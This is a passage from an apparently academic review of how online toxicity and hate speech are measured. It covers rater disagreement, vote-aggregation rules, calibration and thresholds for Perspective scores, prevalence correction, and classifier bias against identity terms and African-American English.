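Raters' racist beliefs, measured with a standard questionnaire, mattered more than their politics. Raters who scored higher on the questionnaire saw less racism in the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation between raters. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found an effect in the same direction.

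Ratings also depend on what raters think of the people a post is about. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 Americans how friendly, helpful, peaceful and intelligent they considered typical members of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals. The same people then judged 56 disputed posts about these groups from the social network Gab. For each extra point raters gave a group for intelligence on an eight-point scale, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech.

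That effect is small, but it was reversed in a larger set of Gab posts that 18 trained students had labelled under the same definition. The students' majority label was more often hate speech for posts about groups that people stereotype as incompetent. Davani and colleagues suggest that training had made the students more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or that the larger set contained more such attacks. If the first explanation is right, hiring different raters can change the measurement even when the definition stays the same.

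Outsiders cannot examine such effects directly in Perspective because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw did not document who its raters were. Sap and colleagues tested indirectly, by comparing Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with different raters' judgments of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for raters who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. This is only weak evidence about whose views Perspective reflects, since both correlations are low and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance.

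### From votes to a label

Researchers who have collected several votes on a comment still need a rule for combining them. Suppose 40% of all potential raters would call a certain comment toxic. If the label comes from one rater chosen at random, it will be "toxic" 40% of the time. If it comes from the majority of three raters, either all three or exactly two must vote for toxic, and the chance of this is

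0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

or about 35%. With more and more raters, the chance of a toxic majority falls towards zero, because most people do not find the comment toxic. Other rules give very different results for the same comment.

| Rule for labelling the comment toxic | Chance of a toxic label |
|---|---|
| One rater says so | 40% |
| At least two of three | 35% |
| At least three of five | 32% |
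| At least 51 of 101 | about 2% |
| At least two of four | 52% |
| At least three of four | 18% |
| Any one of five | 92% |

The rule "at least two of four" is common in practice. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, analysed 1.25 million of the news comments in Jigsaw's Civil Comments data. About two-thirds of these comments have exactly four raters, and a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters say so. A tie is enough, so our comment would be labelled toxic slightly more than half the time, even though most people would disagree with that label.

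Kumar and colleagues considered taking the highest of their five ratings, which corresponds to the last row of the table, but chose the median because a single unusual rater could decide the highest. A researcher who wants to know whether a comment would upset anyone has a reason to prefer the highest rating, but one careless click is then enough to get a comment labeled toxic.

The rule for combining ratings matters most for comments that raters disagree on, but these are common enough to affect totals. On Civil Comments, a single rater calls 10.0% of comments toxic on average, while majority vote labels 7.6% as toxic.

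The rule can also change a finding about behaviour. Yue and Vance compared replies to toxic comments with replies to harmless ones. When one rater decided each label, replies to toxic comments were 1.63 times as likely to be toxic. The ratio was 2.10 with the majority of three raters and 2.39 with all the available raters. The estimate from a statistical model for an unlimited number of raters was 2.82. The ratio rises with more raters because a small panel mislabels more comments, so the toxic and harmless groups get mixed and look more alike. If raters' mistakes are random, a study with few raters per comment will therefore tend to underestimate the link between toxicity and other variables.

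There is no natural cutoff for how many raters are enough. Kumar and colleagues had ten people rate each of 200 comments in a pilot, and checked how soon the share of toxic votes came within 10% of its final value. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments, and five for 78%. They chose five to balance stability against cost, which leaves more than a fifth of comments without a stable result.

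### One rater against the majority

Since raters disagree so much, a classifier's agreement with the gold labels means little without a figure for human agreement to compare it with. Yue and Vance calculated one for Civil Comments by drawing one of each comment's raters at random and comparing that person's vote with the majority vote of the others. Cohen's kappa was 0.43. The single rater flagged 59.5% of the comments that the majority considered toxic and 6.5% of the rest. Because toxic comments are rare, these rates imply that about six in ten of the single rater's flags were on comments that the majority did not consider toxic.

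A classifier with a kappa of 0.43 on these comments therefore agrees with the majority about as much as a typical rater does, although 0.43 would look poor on its own. The best classifiers Yue and Vance tested, which had learned partly from the same raters' labels, reached 0.71. The large language models they tested as labellers ranged from 0.10 to 0.33, so all of them agreed with the majority less than a typical rater did.

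A kappa of 0.71 does not make a classifier a better judge of toxicity than a person, because the classifier has learned to predict the crowd's ratings, while each rater only gave an opinion. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the rater, whose vote had to match a majority of the remaining raters, often just three people.

Researchers should not expect a kappa of 1, even from a perfect classifier. Suppose 60% of people find our comment harmless, and the classifier correctly labels it harmless. With four raters and ties counted as toxic, the gold label would still be "toxic" 52% of the time, and the researchers would then count the correct answer as an error. Chance mistakes in the gold labels make a good classifier look worse than it is, but mistakes that most raters share make a classifier that has learned to repeat them look better than it is. Adding more raters from the same kind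 of people reduces the chance mistakes but not the shared ones.

### What the raters see

The raters for Civil Comments saw each comment alone, even when it was a reply to another comment. Xenos and colleagues later had new raters label some of the same replies with the parent comment shown. In Yue and Vance's analysis of 9,903 of these replies, the raters who saw the parent comment called 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters.

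Missing context may not be the only reason the new group reversed five-sixths of the toxic labels, because the two groups differed in other ways. They were made up of different people, and the new group had five raters per reply, while four is the usual number on Civil Comments, so the tie rule may explain part of the gap. If 20% of people find a reply toxic, at least two of four raters will call it toxic 18% of the time, but at least three of five will do so only 6% of the time. A clean test would randomly assign similar raters to see the parent comment or not, and use the same number of raters per reply in both groups.

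An earlier study, *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (2020), seems to have found a much smaller effect. Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed raters Wikipedia talk page comments with or without the previous comment and the discussion title. In one experiment, about 5% of comments got the opposite label when raters lacked this context.

The two results are more alike than they look, because a fall from 7.2% to 1.2% means that the label changed for at least 6% of the replies, about the same share as on Wikipedia. They differ mainly in the direction of the changes: Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that context made some comments seem worse and others milder, whereas nearly all the net change in the news comments was towards harmless. Because toxic comments are rare, relabelling about one comment in twenty can remove most of the toxic labels if the changes all go the same way.

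Showing raters the context may also affect comparisons between replies. In the Xenos data, replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely to be toxic as other replies under the original labels, and 3.36 times as likely under the labels from raters who saw the parent comment. The second figure is based on only about 120 toxic replies, so it is imprecise.

Labels from raters who saw only the comment are a fair test of whether a classifier that reads only the comment has learned its task. But a study of how people treat each other in conversations needs labels from raters who have read the thread. Adding context may not help the classifier itself, since Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of doing so and found no evidence of improvement.

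### One label, many judgments or a scale

Researchers disagree about what to do with this variation. The traditional approach is to keep a single majority label. A two-valued label suits moderators, who must either remove a comment or leave it up. Having a single label also lets researchers compare classifiers on the same test and prevents one eccentric rater from deciding the outcome. Defenders can also argue that some disagreement is error, which a clear definition and better training should reduce. But Sap and colleagues note that raters still disagree widely when given a detailed definition of hate speech.

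The main objection to majority voting is that it can override the raters who know most about a form of abuse. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, 16% of participants were LGBTQ+. If researchers draw panels of five at random from such a group, 42% of the panels will have no LGBTQ+ member and only 3% will have an LGBTQ+ majority. Raters who are not LGBTQ+ would therefore decide nearly every label on anti-gay comments, including comments on which the two groups disagree.

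Sap and colleagues therefore recommend predicting the distribution of judgments, across all raters or for particular groups. Our comment would keep its 40%, and a separate figure could show that, say, 70% of raters from the group it targets find it toxic.

This approach needs far more ratings, at least for testing. The share of toxic votes among four raters is typically off by about 24 percentage points for a comment like ours, and even with 50 raters it is off by about 7. The researcher must also decide which groups matter. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that the usual demographic groups capture only a small part of the disagreement. Adjusting the threshold for calling a comment toxic to suit each individual raised accuracy by 86% on average, while adjusting it to suit each demographic group raised accuracy by only 22%.

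Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech scale, by contrast, removes the differences between raters from the measurement. In its Rasch model, the log-odds that a rater answers yes to a yes-or-no question are θ − δ − α, where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard the question is to agree with, and α is how lenient the rater is. When θ equals δ, a rater of average leniency (α = 0) says yes half the time, a strict rater (α = −1) 73% of the time and a lenient one (α = 1) 27%, so a majority vote would depend on who was on the panel. The model estimates each rater's leniency from all the comments that person has judged. A comment's estimated hatefulness can therefore be higher if two lenient raters said yes to it than if two strict ones did.

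The result is a severity scale rather than a yes or no, and comments can be compared even if different people rated them. But the model assumes that each rater is equally lenient towards all comments. In Sap and colleagues' study, conservative raters were more lenient than liberal raters towards anti-Black posts but stricter towards swearing, so a single value of α can't describe both tendencies. Davani and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fitting a separate Rasch model to the posts about each group. They found that raters' strictness varied with how competent they considered the group.

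Whether to adjust for raters' severity is also a question of values that statistics cannot settle. If people who have been harassed rate comments more severely, the model subtracts the extra severity. This suits a researcher who wants to compare comments on a common scale, but it removes information that a researcher would need to measure how much abuse these people experience.

Whichever method they prefer, researchers should keep and publish each rater's individual votes, along with what they know about the raters. Others can then calculate a majority, a distribution or a Rasch scale from the votes, which they couldn't recover from a majority label alone. Yue and Vance could compare voting rules only because the Civil Comments release includes the share of toxic votes and the number of raters for each comment.

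### Language models as predictors of a group's ratings

Collecting separate ratings from every group is expensive, so some researchers ask other people to estimate how a group would respond. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of such estimates with those made by large language models. Its main dataset had 120 comments with direct ratings from women and men, at least 50 per comment from the group in question, and the researchers added ratings from non-binary people. The models and a separate set of people estimated what percentage of each group would find a comment toxic.

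A single estimate from any of three GPT models was more accurate than a single person's guess, for all three groups. On average, people underestimated how many members of a group would object, and their guesses varied widely. Amin and colleagues break the expected squared error of an average of k guesses into three parts:

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the average bias of the guesses, V is how much they vary, and γ is how strongly their errors are correlated. Averaging more guesses shrinks only the last term. V is large for people, so the average of a crowd's guesses improves quickly at first and then levels off. A model gives nearly the same answer each time, so its V is small, but running it again does little to remove its bias.

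A single model estimate of women's ratings was about as accurate as the average of ratings from three to five women. This is useful when a study could afford only three to five raters anyway, but it is a low standard because the average of four ratings can be far off.

The models predicted a group's ratings less accurately as the group became more specific or less common. When Amin and colleagues tested this on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, one model's error grew steadily as they narrowed the group by adding traits such as race and education. People were also better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes increased the error, apparently because the model applied its own rules for what is toxic instead of estimating the group's ratings.

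These results differ from those of Yue and Vance, whose language models agreed with the majority less than a single rater did, but the two studies also set different tasks. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of people would object to each comment, using a small set balanced by toxicity. Yue and Vance asked for a yes-or-no judgment on ordinary news comments, few of which were toxic. A model can accurately estimate how many people would object and still flag far too many comments when it has to say whether each one is toxic.

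Language models can reasonably replace a handful of raters when the group is large and the researcher wants its average opinion. They are least reliable for small groups, which are also the hardest to recruit. Before relying on a model's estimates for such a group, a researcher still has to collect enough ratings from its members to measure the model's bias.

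## Scores, thresholds and estimates of how much abuse there is

Researchers who use a ready-made classifier get a number for each text, such as 0.7, without seeing any of the raters' votes. They have to turn thousands or millions of these numbers into an estimate of how much abuse there is.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw's documentation for developers, which a user quotes on GitHub, describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) repeats the documentation's example, in which the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that eight out of ten people would find it toxic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* likewise takes 0.8 to mean that around 80% of users would judge a tweet toxic.

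Rieder and Skop (2021) point out in *The fabrics of machine moderation* that a score read this way doesn't measure severity. Nearly everyone might call "You are an idiot" toxic, although it is a mild insult. Perhaps only half of readers would see a threat in a remark about where someone's children go to school, so the insult would get the higher score. Jigsaw's raters graded comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", but Jigsaw combined their answers into one label. Jigsaw also invites confusion by describing the scores on its public website as based on the "perceived impact" a text may have in a conversation, which sounds more like severity.

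An average score of 0.2 across a community's posts also doesn't mean that 20% of them are toxic.

The meaning of a score is even less clear when researchers score a person instead of a post. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains a score of 0.7 as seven out of ten people finding a text toxic, but it joins all of a user's posts into one text and scores that. *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* (2024) does the same with the replies to each user. Seven out of ten people might find something toxic in the combined text even if nearly every tweet in it is harmless. If Perspective ignored everything after the first 501 characters, as Talas and Hutchings found, the score may depend on only the first few tweets.

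### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if about 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are toxic by the gold labels, and the same holds for every other score. To check this, researchers sample texts from the whole range of scores, have people label them, and compare the scores with the share labeled toxic at each level.

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) compared toxicity scores with human labels for tweets to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They sampled 1,000 of 8.93 million tweets, taking 50 from each 0.05-wide band of scores because a simple random sample would have contained few high scores. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and the majority label was used. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had only about a 20% chance of being toxic.

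That figure depends on the annotators, who disagreed widely. One marked 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic and another marked 103. All five had spent weeks labelling hate speech for other projects, which may have made them less likely to call ordinary rudeness toxic. Still, Perspective's scores were too high by every annotator's standard.

Researchers can repair such scores by recalibrating them. One common method, isotonic regression, fits a stepped curve that converts each old score into a new one and never falls as the old score rises. It picks the curve with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared gap between score and label:

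Brier score = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of texts, s is a text's score, and y is 1 if the text is toxic and 0 if it is not. Vidgen and colleagues preferred a smooth curve fitted with Bayesian statistics, which also shows how uncertain each new score is. On tweets held back for testing, recalibration cut the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.06. Much of this gain probably came from simply lowering the scores. If 10% of the tweets were toxic, giving every tweet a score of 0.1 would produce a Brier score of 0.09. Recalibration keeps the tweets in the same order, so it doesn't make the classifier any better at ranking them.

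Jigsaw had calibrated Perspective with isotonic regression. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of how readily language models produce toxic text, gives this as the reason for reading the scores as probabilities. The data Jigsaw used is a problem because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's 2017 documentation states that it normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Vidgen and colleagues understood the main aim of the calibration as letting moderators keep using a threshold of 0.8 when Jigsaw updated the model.

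Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated on such a half-toxic dataset. A score of 0.7 then means that a toxic text is 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to get this score as a harmless one. In a population where a share p of posts is toxic, the odds that a post with score s is toxic are

odds = s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

If 2% of posts are toxic, the odds that a post scoring 0.7 is toxic are 2.33 × 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.048, a probability of about 4.5%. At a score of 0.9 the probability is 16%, and only at 0.98 is a post as likely to be toxic as not. The calculation assumes that toxic posts have the same spread of scores in both places, and that harmless posts do too.

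This is compatible with Jigsaw's explanation. The share of people who would object to a particular comment doesn't depend on the comments around it, but the classifier gives the same score to many different comments, and more of them are harmless where toxicity is rare. Jigsaw's "eight out of ten people" therefore describes what the score was meant to estimate, but it is a poor guide to ordinary posts. Hartmann and colleagues go further and say that the score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among raters. They are right that nobody can assume any of these without checking the posts in question.

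Whether a score is calibrated also depends on the kind of label it predicts. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, a majority of five raters will do so 84% of the time. A score of 0.7 would be correct as an estimate of the share of raters who call the comment toxic, but too low as the probability that the majority label is toxic.

### Choosing a threshold

Many researchers avoid interpreting individual scores by counting the posts above a threshold. *RealToxicityPrompts* uses 0.5. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of Reddit comments, uses 0.75 and attributes the figure to the API documentation, while Vidgen and colleagues report that Perspective recommended 0.8. The GitHub user thought the recommendation for social scientists was 0.7. Jigsaw may have given different advice at different times or for different purposes, but a researcher who follows "the recommended threshold" could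 evidently end up using 0.7, 0.75 or 0.8. Some researchers use the severe toxicity score instead, and *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) lists four studies that did so with a threshold of 0.8.

Researchers can also test thresholds on their own data. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023), a study of how Twitter users respond to toxic replies, tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and chose 0.6, where the classifications matched hand labels 95% of the time. This is better than adopting a threshold from elsewhere, although accuracy is a weak test when toxic posts are rare.

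The choice of threshold matters most for people who receive little abuse. Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the 2017 election, received about 3,700 tweets during the campaign. Two of them scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, so lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 multiplied the number of tweets counted as abusive by five. It also changed when the abuse seemed to occur. Diane Abbott received 126,000 tweets, and her timeline of abuse at a threshold of 0.8 looked much like the one based on recalibrated scores.

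Vidgen and colleagues recommend adding up recalibrated scores instead of using a threshold. If 50 tweets each have a 20% chance of being toxic, about ten should be toxic, even though none would pass a threshold of 0.5. Adding up the original scores would greatly exaggerate the amount of abuse.

### Different summaries of the same scores

Researchers who don't use a threshold usually report an average. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* gives the mean and median score of the comments it studies, and *Characterization of Political Polarized Users Attacked by Language Toxicity on Twitter* reports the maximum and median for users on the left, right and centre.

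These summaries can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose communities A and B have five posts each. The posts in A score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90, and those in B score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.65.

| Summary | Community A | Community B | More toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.24 | 0.45 | B |
| Median score | 0.10 | 0.40 | B |
| Share above 0.5 | 20% | 40% | B |
| Share above 0.6 | 20% | 20% | Equal |
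| Share above 0.7 | 20% | 0% | A |
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.65 | A |

Community A is mostly friendly but has one post that is very likely toxic, while Community B has many doubtful ones. A high threshold suits a researcher who wants to know how often people encounter unmistakable abuse. The mean uses every score, but it treats the step from 0.1 to 0.3 as equal to the step from 0.7 to 0.9. Vidgen and colleagues warn that uncalibrated scores only rank texts, so equal steps may not mean equal changes in probability.

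Shafin and Ahmed (2025), in *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations*, counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on any of six attributes. They applied this rule to 56 million posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to state-run influence campaigns, and 1.53% qualified. Counting only posts with a toxicity score above 0.5 would have reduced the result by a third, to 1.02%.

Their check against human judgment can't establish the true share of toxic posts. Two annotators labelled 500 English posts, half of which Perspective had apparently flagged as toxic. The first annotator disagreed with Perspective on about 51 posts. If all of these were false alarms, a fifth of the flags were wrong, and the true share would be about 1.2%. If all of them were toxic posts that Perspective had missed, a fifth of the unflagged posts were toxic, and the true share would be about 22%. (Both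 figures assume that Perspective flagged English posts as often as the rest.) The reported agreement of roughly 90% is consistent with either case, because unflagged posts make up half of the sample but more than 98% of the data.

Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Manual validation of toxicity detection*, report a similar check for a study of political TikTok videos. The study used continuous scores, so for the check they counted a video as toxic if it scored above the median of their dataset. The resulting labels matched human labels for 92 of 100 videos. This is good evidence that the scores can separate the more toxic half of these videos from the less toxic half. But a median split labels half of any dataset toxic, so it can't be used to estimate how common toxicity is.

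### From flag rate to prevalence

Even a fairly accurate classifier overstates the amount of abuse when abuse is rare. Suppose 2% of posts are toxic, and a classifier has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 posts, it flags 160 of the 200 toxic ones and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. That makes 650 flags, or 6.5% of all posts, which is more than three times the true share. Only 160 of the 650 flags, about a quarter, are correct.

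If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards. The flag rate is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Here it gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, the correct 2%.

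The correction only works with error rates that apply to the posts being studied. Rates from a published benchmark or from another platform, where people write differently, may be wrong for them. The table shows how the estimate changes when the flag rate is still 6.5% but the error rates are wrong.

| True-positive rate used | False-positive rate used | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 5% (correct) | 2.0% |
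| 60% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 7% | −0.7% |

A large mistake in the true-positive rate changes the estimate little, but a mistake of two percentage points in the false-positive rate can more than double it or make it negative. Even error rates measured on the right posts can be too imprecise. If researchers estimate the false-positive rate from 500 harmless posts and get 5%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 7%, nearly the whole range in the table.

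### A representative day on Twitter

Researchers rarely know how a classifier performs on ordinary posts, because most test datasets contain a far higher share of abuse. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a more realistic test dataset for hate speech, *HateDay*. They started from nearly all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and left out retweets. They then drew 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages and from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English, for a total of 240,000. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the tweet received the majority label.

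On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets that were not hate speech were between 2.5 and 19 times as common.

The researchers compared classifiers by average precision, which they calculate by ranking tweets from the highest score to the lowest and averaging the precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking gets 100%, while a random one gets roughly the prevalence, here 0.7%. The classifiers averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences written to probe known weaknesses, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets. For English, the average precision of Perspective's identity attack score fell from 58.9% on the academic datasets to 10.1% on the random tweets, though it still beat the other models tested.

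Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate performance. This is correct if performance means precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful. But a large part of the drop would happen even if the classifiers had the same error rates on every dataset, because precision falls when hateful posts are rarer. The classifier from the worked example, which flags 80% of hateful posts and 5% of other posts, would have a precision of 94% on a dataset that is half hateful and only 10% on one where 0.7% of posts are hateful.

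Rarity is only part of the explanation. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, so the classifiers often misclassified coarse language as hate. The classifiers were also more likely to miss political hate, which was common on Twitter but scarce in academic datasets.

To catch more than 80% of the hate, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million English tweets a day. At the average prevalence, about one in 18 of the tweets they reviewed would be hateful. If they reviewed the highest-scoring 1% of tweets, they would find 20–40% of the hate in most languages and countries.

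The results come from one day on one platform, and some samples contained very few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India. The two general-purpose language models tested were small ones from 2024, so their poor results are weak evidence about the LLM labellers available now. The prevalence estimates may also be slightly low, because Twitter could have removed some hateful tweets in the ten minutes before the researchers' source collected them.

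### Correcting a comparison between communities

Researchers often use prevalence estimates to compare groups, and the correction then has to work for each group. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the correction in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of arguments about generative AI on Reddit between November 2022 and June 2026. They compared 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI with four general communities about AI. They used an LLM, GPT-5.4-mini, to label about 336,000 posts by Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. To check its labels, three researchers labelled a random sample of 766 posts, and the model's agreement with them was fairly good (Cohen's kappa of 0.72).

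Zhang and colleagues compared polarised communities with general ones using an odds ratio. The odds of a toxic post are the number of toxic posts divided by the number of harmless ones, and the odds ratio is the odds in the polarised communities divided by the odds in the general ones. They calculated it from the labeller's flags, from those flags after the Rogan–Gladen correction, and from the human labels alone. The corrected shares below follow from their error counts.

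| Basis of the estimate | Toxic posts, polarised communities | Toxic posts, general communities | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's flags | 30.0% | 4.4% | 9.23 |
| Flags after correction | 29.9% | 3.7% | 11.10 |
| Human labels only | 27.5% | 1.8% | 20.42 |

The estimates for the polarised communities hardly differ, because the labeller's false alarms and misses there almost cancelled out. Nearly all of the gap between 11 and 20 comes from the general communities, where people marked just 7 of 384 posts as toxic. The labeller found five of these and wrongly flagged seven of the other 377, so the correction gives

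(0.0443 − 0.0186) / (0.714 − 0.0186) = 0.037

The labeller flagged 4.4% of all posts in the general communities but only 3.1% of those in the human-labelled sample. This difference could easily arise by chance in 384 posts, and it suggests that the sample happened to contain fewer toxic posts than usual. The correction starts from the flag rate in all 270,869 posts, whereas the human-only estimate uses only the sample. With seven more toxic posts in that sample, the human-only odds ratio would have been 10 instead of 20.

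An odds ratio of about 11 is therefore more believable than 20, but it is also imprecise, because the correction's error rates come from the same few posts. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone means the corrected share for the general communities could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The polarised communities are much more toxic on any of these estimates.

The study also shows why each group needs its own error rates. The labeller wrongly flagged 9.0% of harmless posts in the polarised communities, where harsh criticism is common, but only 1.9% in the general ones. The pooled false-positive rate of 4.9% is higher than the share of all posts flagged in the general communities (4.4%), so correcting with pooled rates would have produced a negative estimate of toxic posts there. Better estimates for such communities require a lot of labelling, because if 1.8% of posts are toxic, researchers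 have to label about 5,500 random posts to find 100 toxic ones.

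## Errors that differ by dialect, identity and language

A classifier's error rates often depend on who wrote a post, whom it is about and what language it is in. Researchers who compare such groups can then find a difference caused only by the errors. To rule this out, they need measurement invariance, which means that the same score means the same thing in every group. According to *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of a children's intelligence test, a test should show a difference between people only if they differ in what it measures.

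### How a classifier invents a difference

Suppose researchers compare 10,000 posts from group A with 10,000 from group B, and 5% of each group's posts are toxic. Their classifier catches 70% of the toxic posts in both groups, but it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts in group A and 6% in group B, perhaps because group B uses more slang.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 500 | 500 |
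| Toxic posts flagged | 350 | 350 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 190 | 570 |
| Flag rate | 5.4% | 9.2% |

Group B looks 1.7 times as toxic as group A. Collecting more posts doesn't help, because it only makes the false difference look more certain. If a share p of posts is toxic in both groups, the invented difference is

p × (gap in true-positive rates) + (1 − p) × (gap in false-positive rates)

Because p is usually small, a gap between groups in false-positive rates affects their flag rates far more than an equal gap in true-positive rates. In this example, the four-point gap in false-positive rates adds 3.8 points to group B's flag rate, while a four-point gap in true-positive rates would add only 0.2 points.

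Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) tested ways of counting the values that texts express, and found that one method understated differences between languages by about 40%. Differences between genres came out the right size only because two errors cancelled out.

For studies that average scores, psychologists write the requirement as

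score = ν + λ × true toxicity + error

where ν is the score of a completely harmless text and λ is how strongly scores respond to toxicity. *Position* (2025), a paper about psychological tests, calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. It also describes a weaker form, in which λ is the same in every group but ν is not. Researchers can then study what makes toxicity rise or fall within a group, but they can't compare the groups' averages.

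### Identity terms

Jigsaw's own researchers documented one of the first such errors. In 2018, Dixon, Li and colleagues reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores. They built their test set by putting different identity terms into the same simple phrases, which produced about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They blamed imbalances in the training data. If most training comments containing "gay" are attacks, the model learns to treat the word itself as a sign of attack.

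Researchers at Google and Jigsaw then published several responses. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) pointed out that classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". They proposed three remedies, one of which hides identity terms from the model. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan (2019) added new measures of bias and a large set of real comments in which crowdworkers had marked references to identity. Jigsaw also ran a public competition on the problem, a step that Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider.

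AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 0.32 for toxicity, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 0.03. Both scores fall below the usual thresholds for toxicity, so the gap would distort a study that averages scores more than one that counts comments flagged as toxic.

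The problem persisted in 2024. Between March and August of that year, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and tools from Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud. In one experiment, they replaced a word for a minority with its majority counterpart and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. This produced 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab.

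Identity terms still bias the scores of newer tools, but the size of the bias depends on the tool and the group. LGBTQ+ terms raised scores in every service and both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, enough to push a mildly rude comment over most thresholds. Words for women and Black people had small effects, and words for Latinos often lowered the score. Amazon's tool reacted most strongly to Muslim and Jewish terms, while OpenAI's was the least biased overall.

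The training data are a likely reason for these errors. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the researchers' neutral words for a minority were labelled "hate speech".

### African-American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that raters of several widely used datasets marked tweets as toxic more often when the tweets contained features of African-American English. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. For one dataset, the University of Washington's Allen School (2019) reports false-positive rates of 26% for harmless tweets in African-American English and 5% for those in general American English. If the two groups in the worked example had these false-positive rates, their flag rates would be 28% and 8%.

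*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found that classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in Standard American English, so the cause was not one team's careless labelling. But a higher flag rate is weaker evidence of bias than a higher false-positive rate, because the two sets of tweets could differ in how toxic they really are.

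Perspective had the problem too. Fortune (2019) reports that Sap, Card and colleagues ran the same test on it, and Hartmann and colleagues list African-American English among the kinds of text it flags too often. In the 2024 audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sorted 928 false positives by cause. Dialect accounted for 5% of Perspective's false positives, 7% of OpenAI's and Amazon's, 6% of Microsoft's and 1% of Google's. All five tools still made this kind of error, but these percentages are shares of each tool's false positives, so they don't measure how often the tools flag harmless tweets in dialect.

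### Reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and coded hate

Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) used drag queens' tweets to test how Perspective handles reclaimed slurs. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues summarise the study as finding that Perspective systematically flagged too much speech by LGBTQ+ communities and too much counterspeech.

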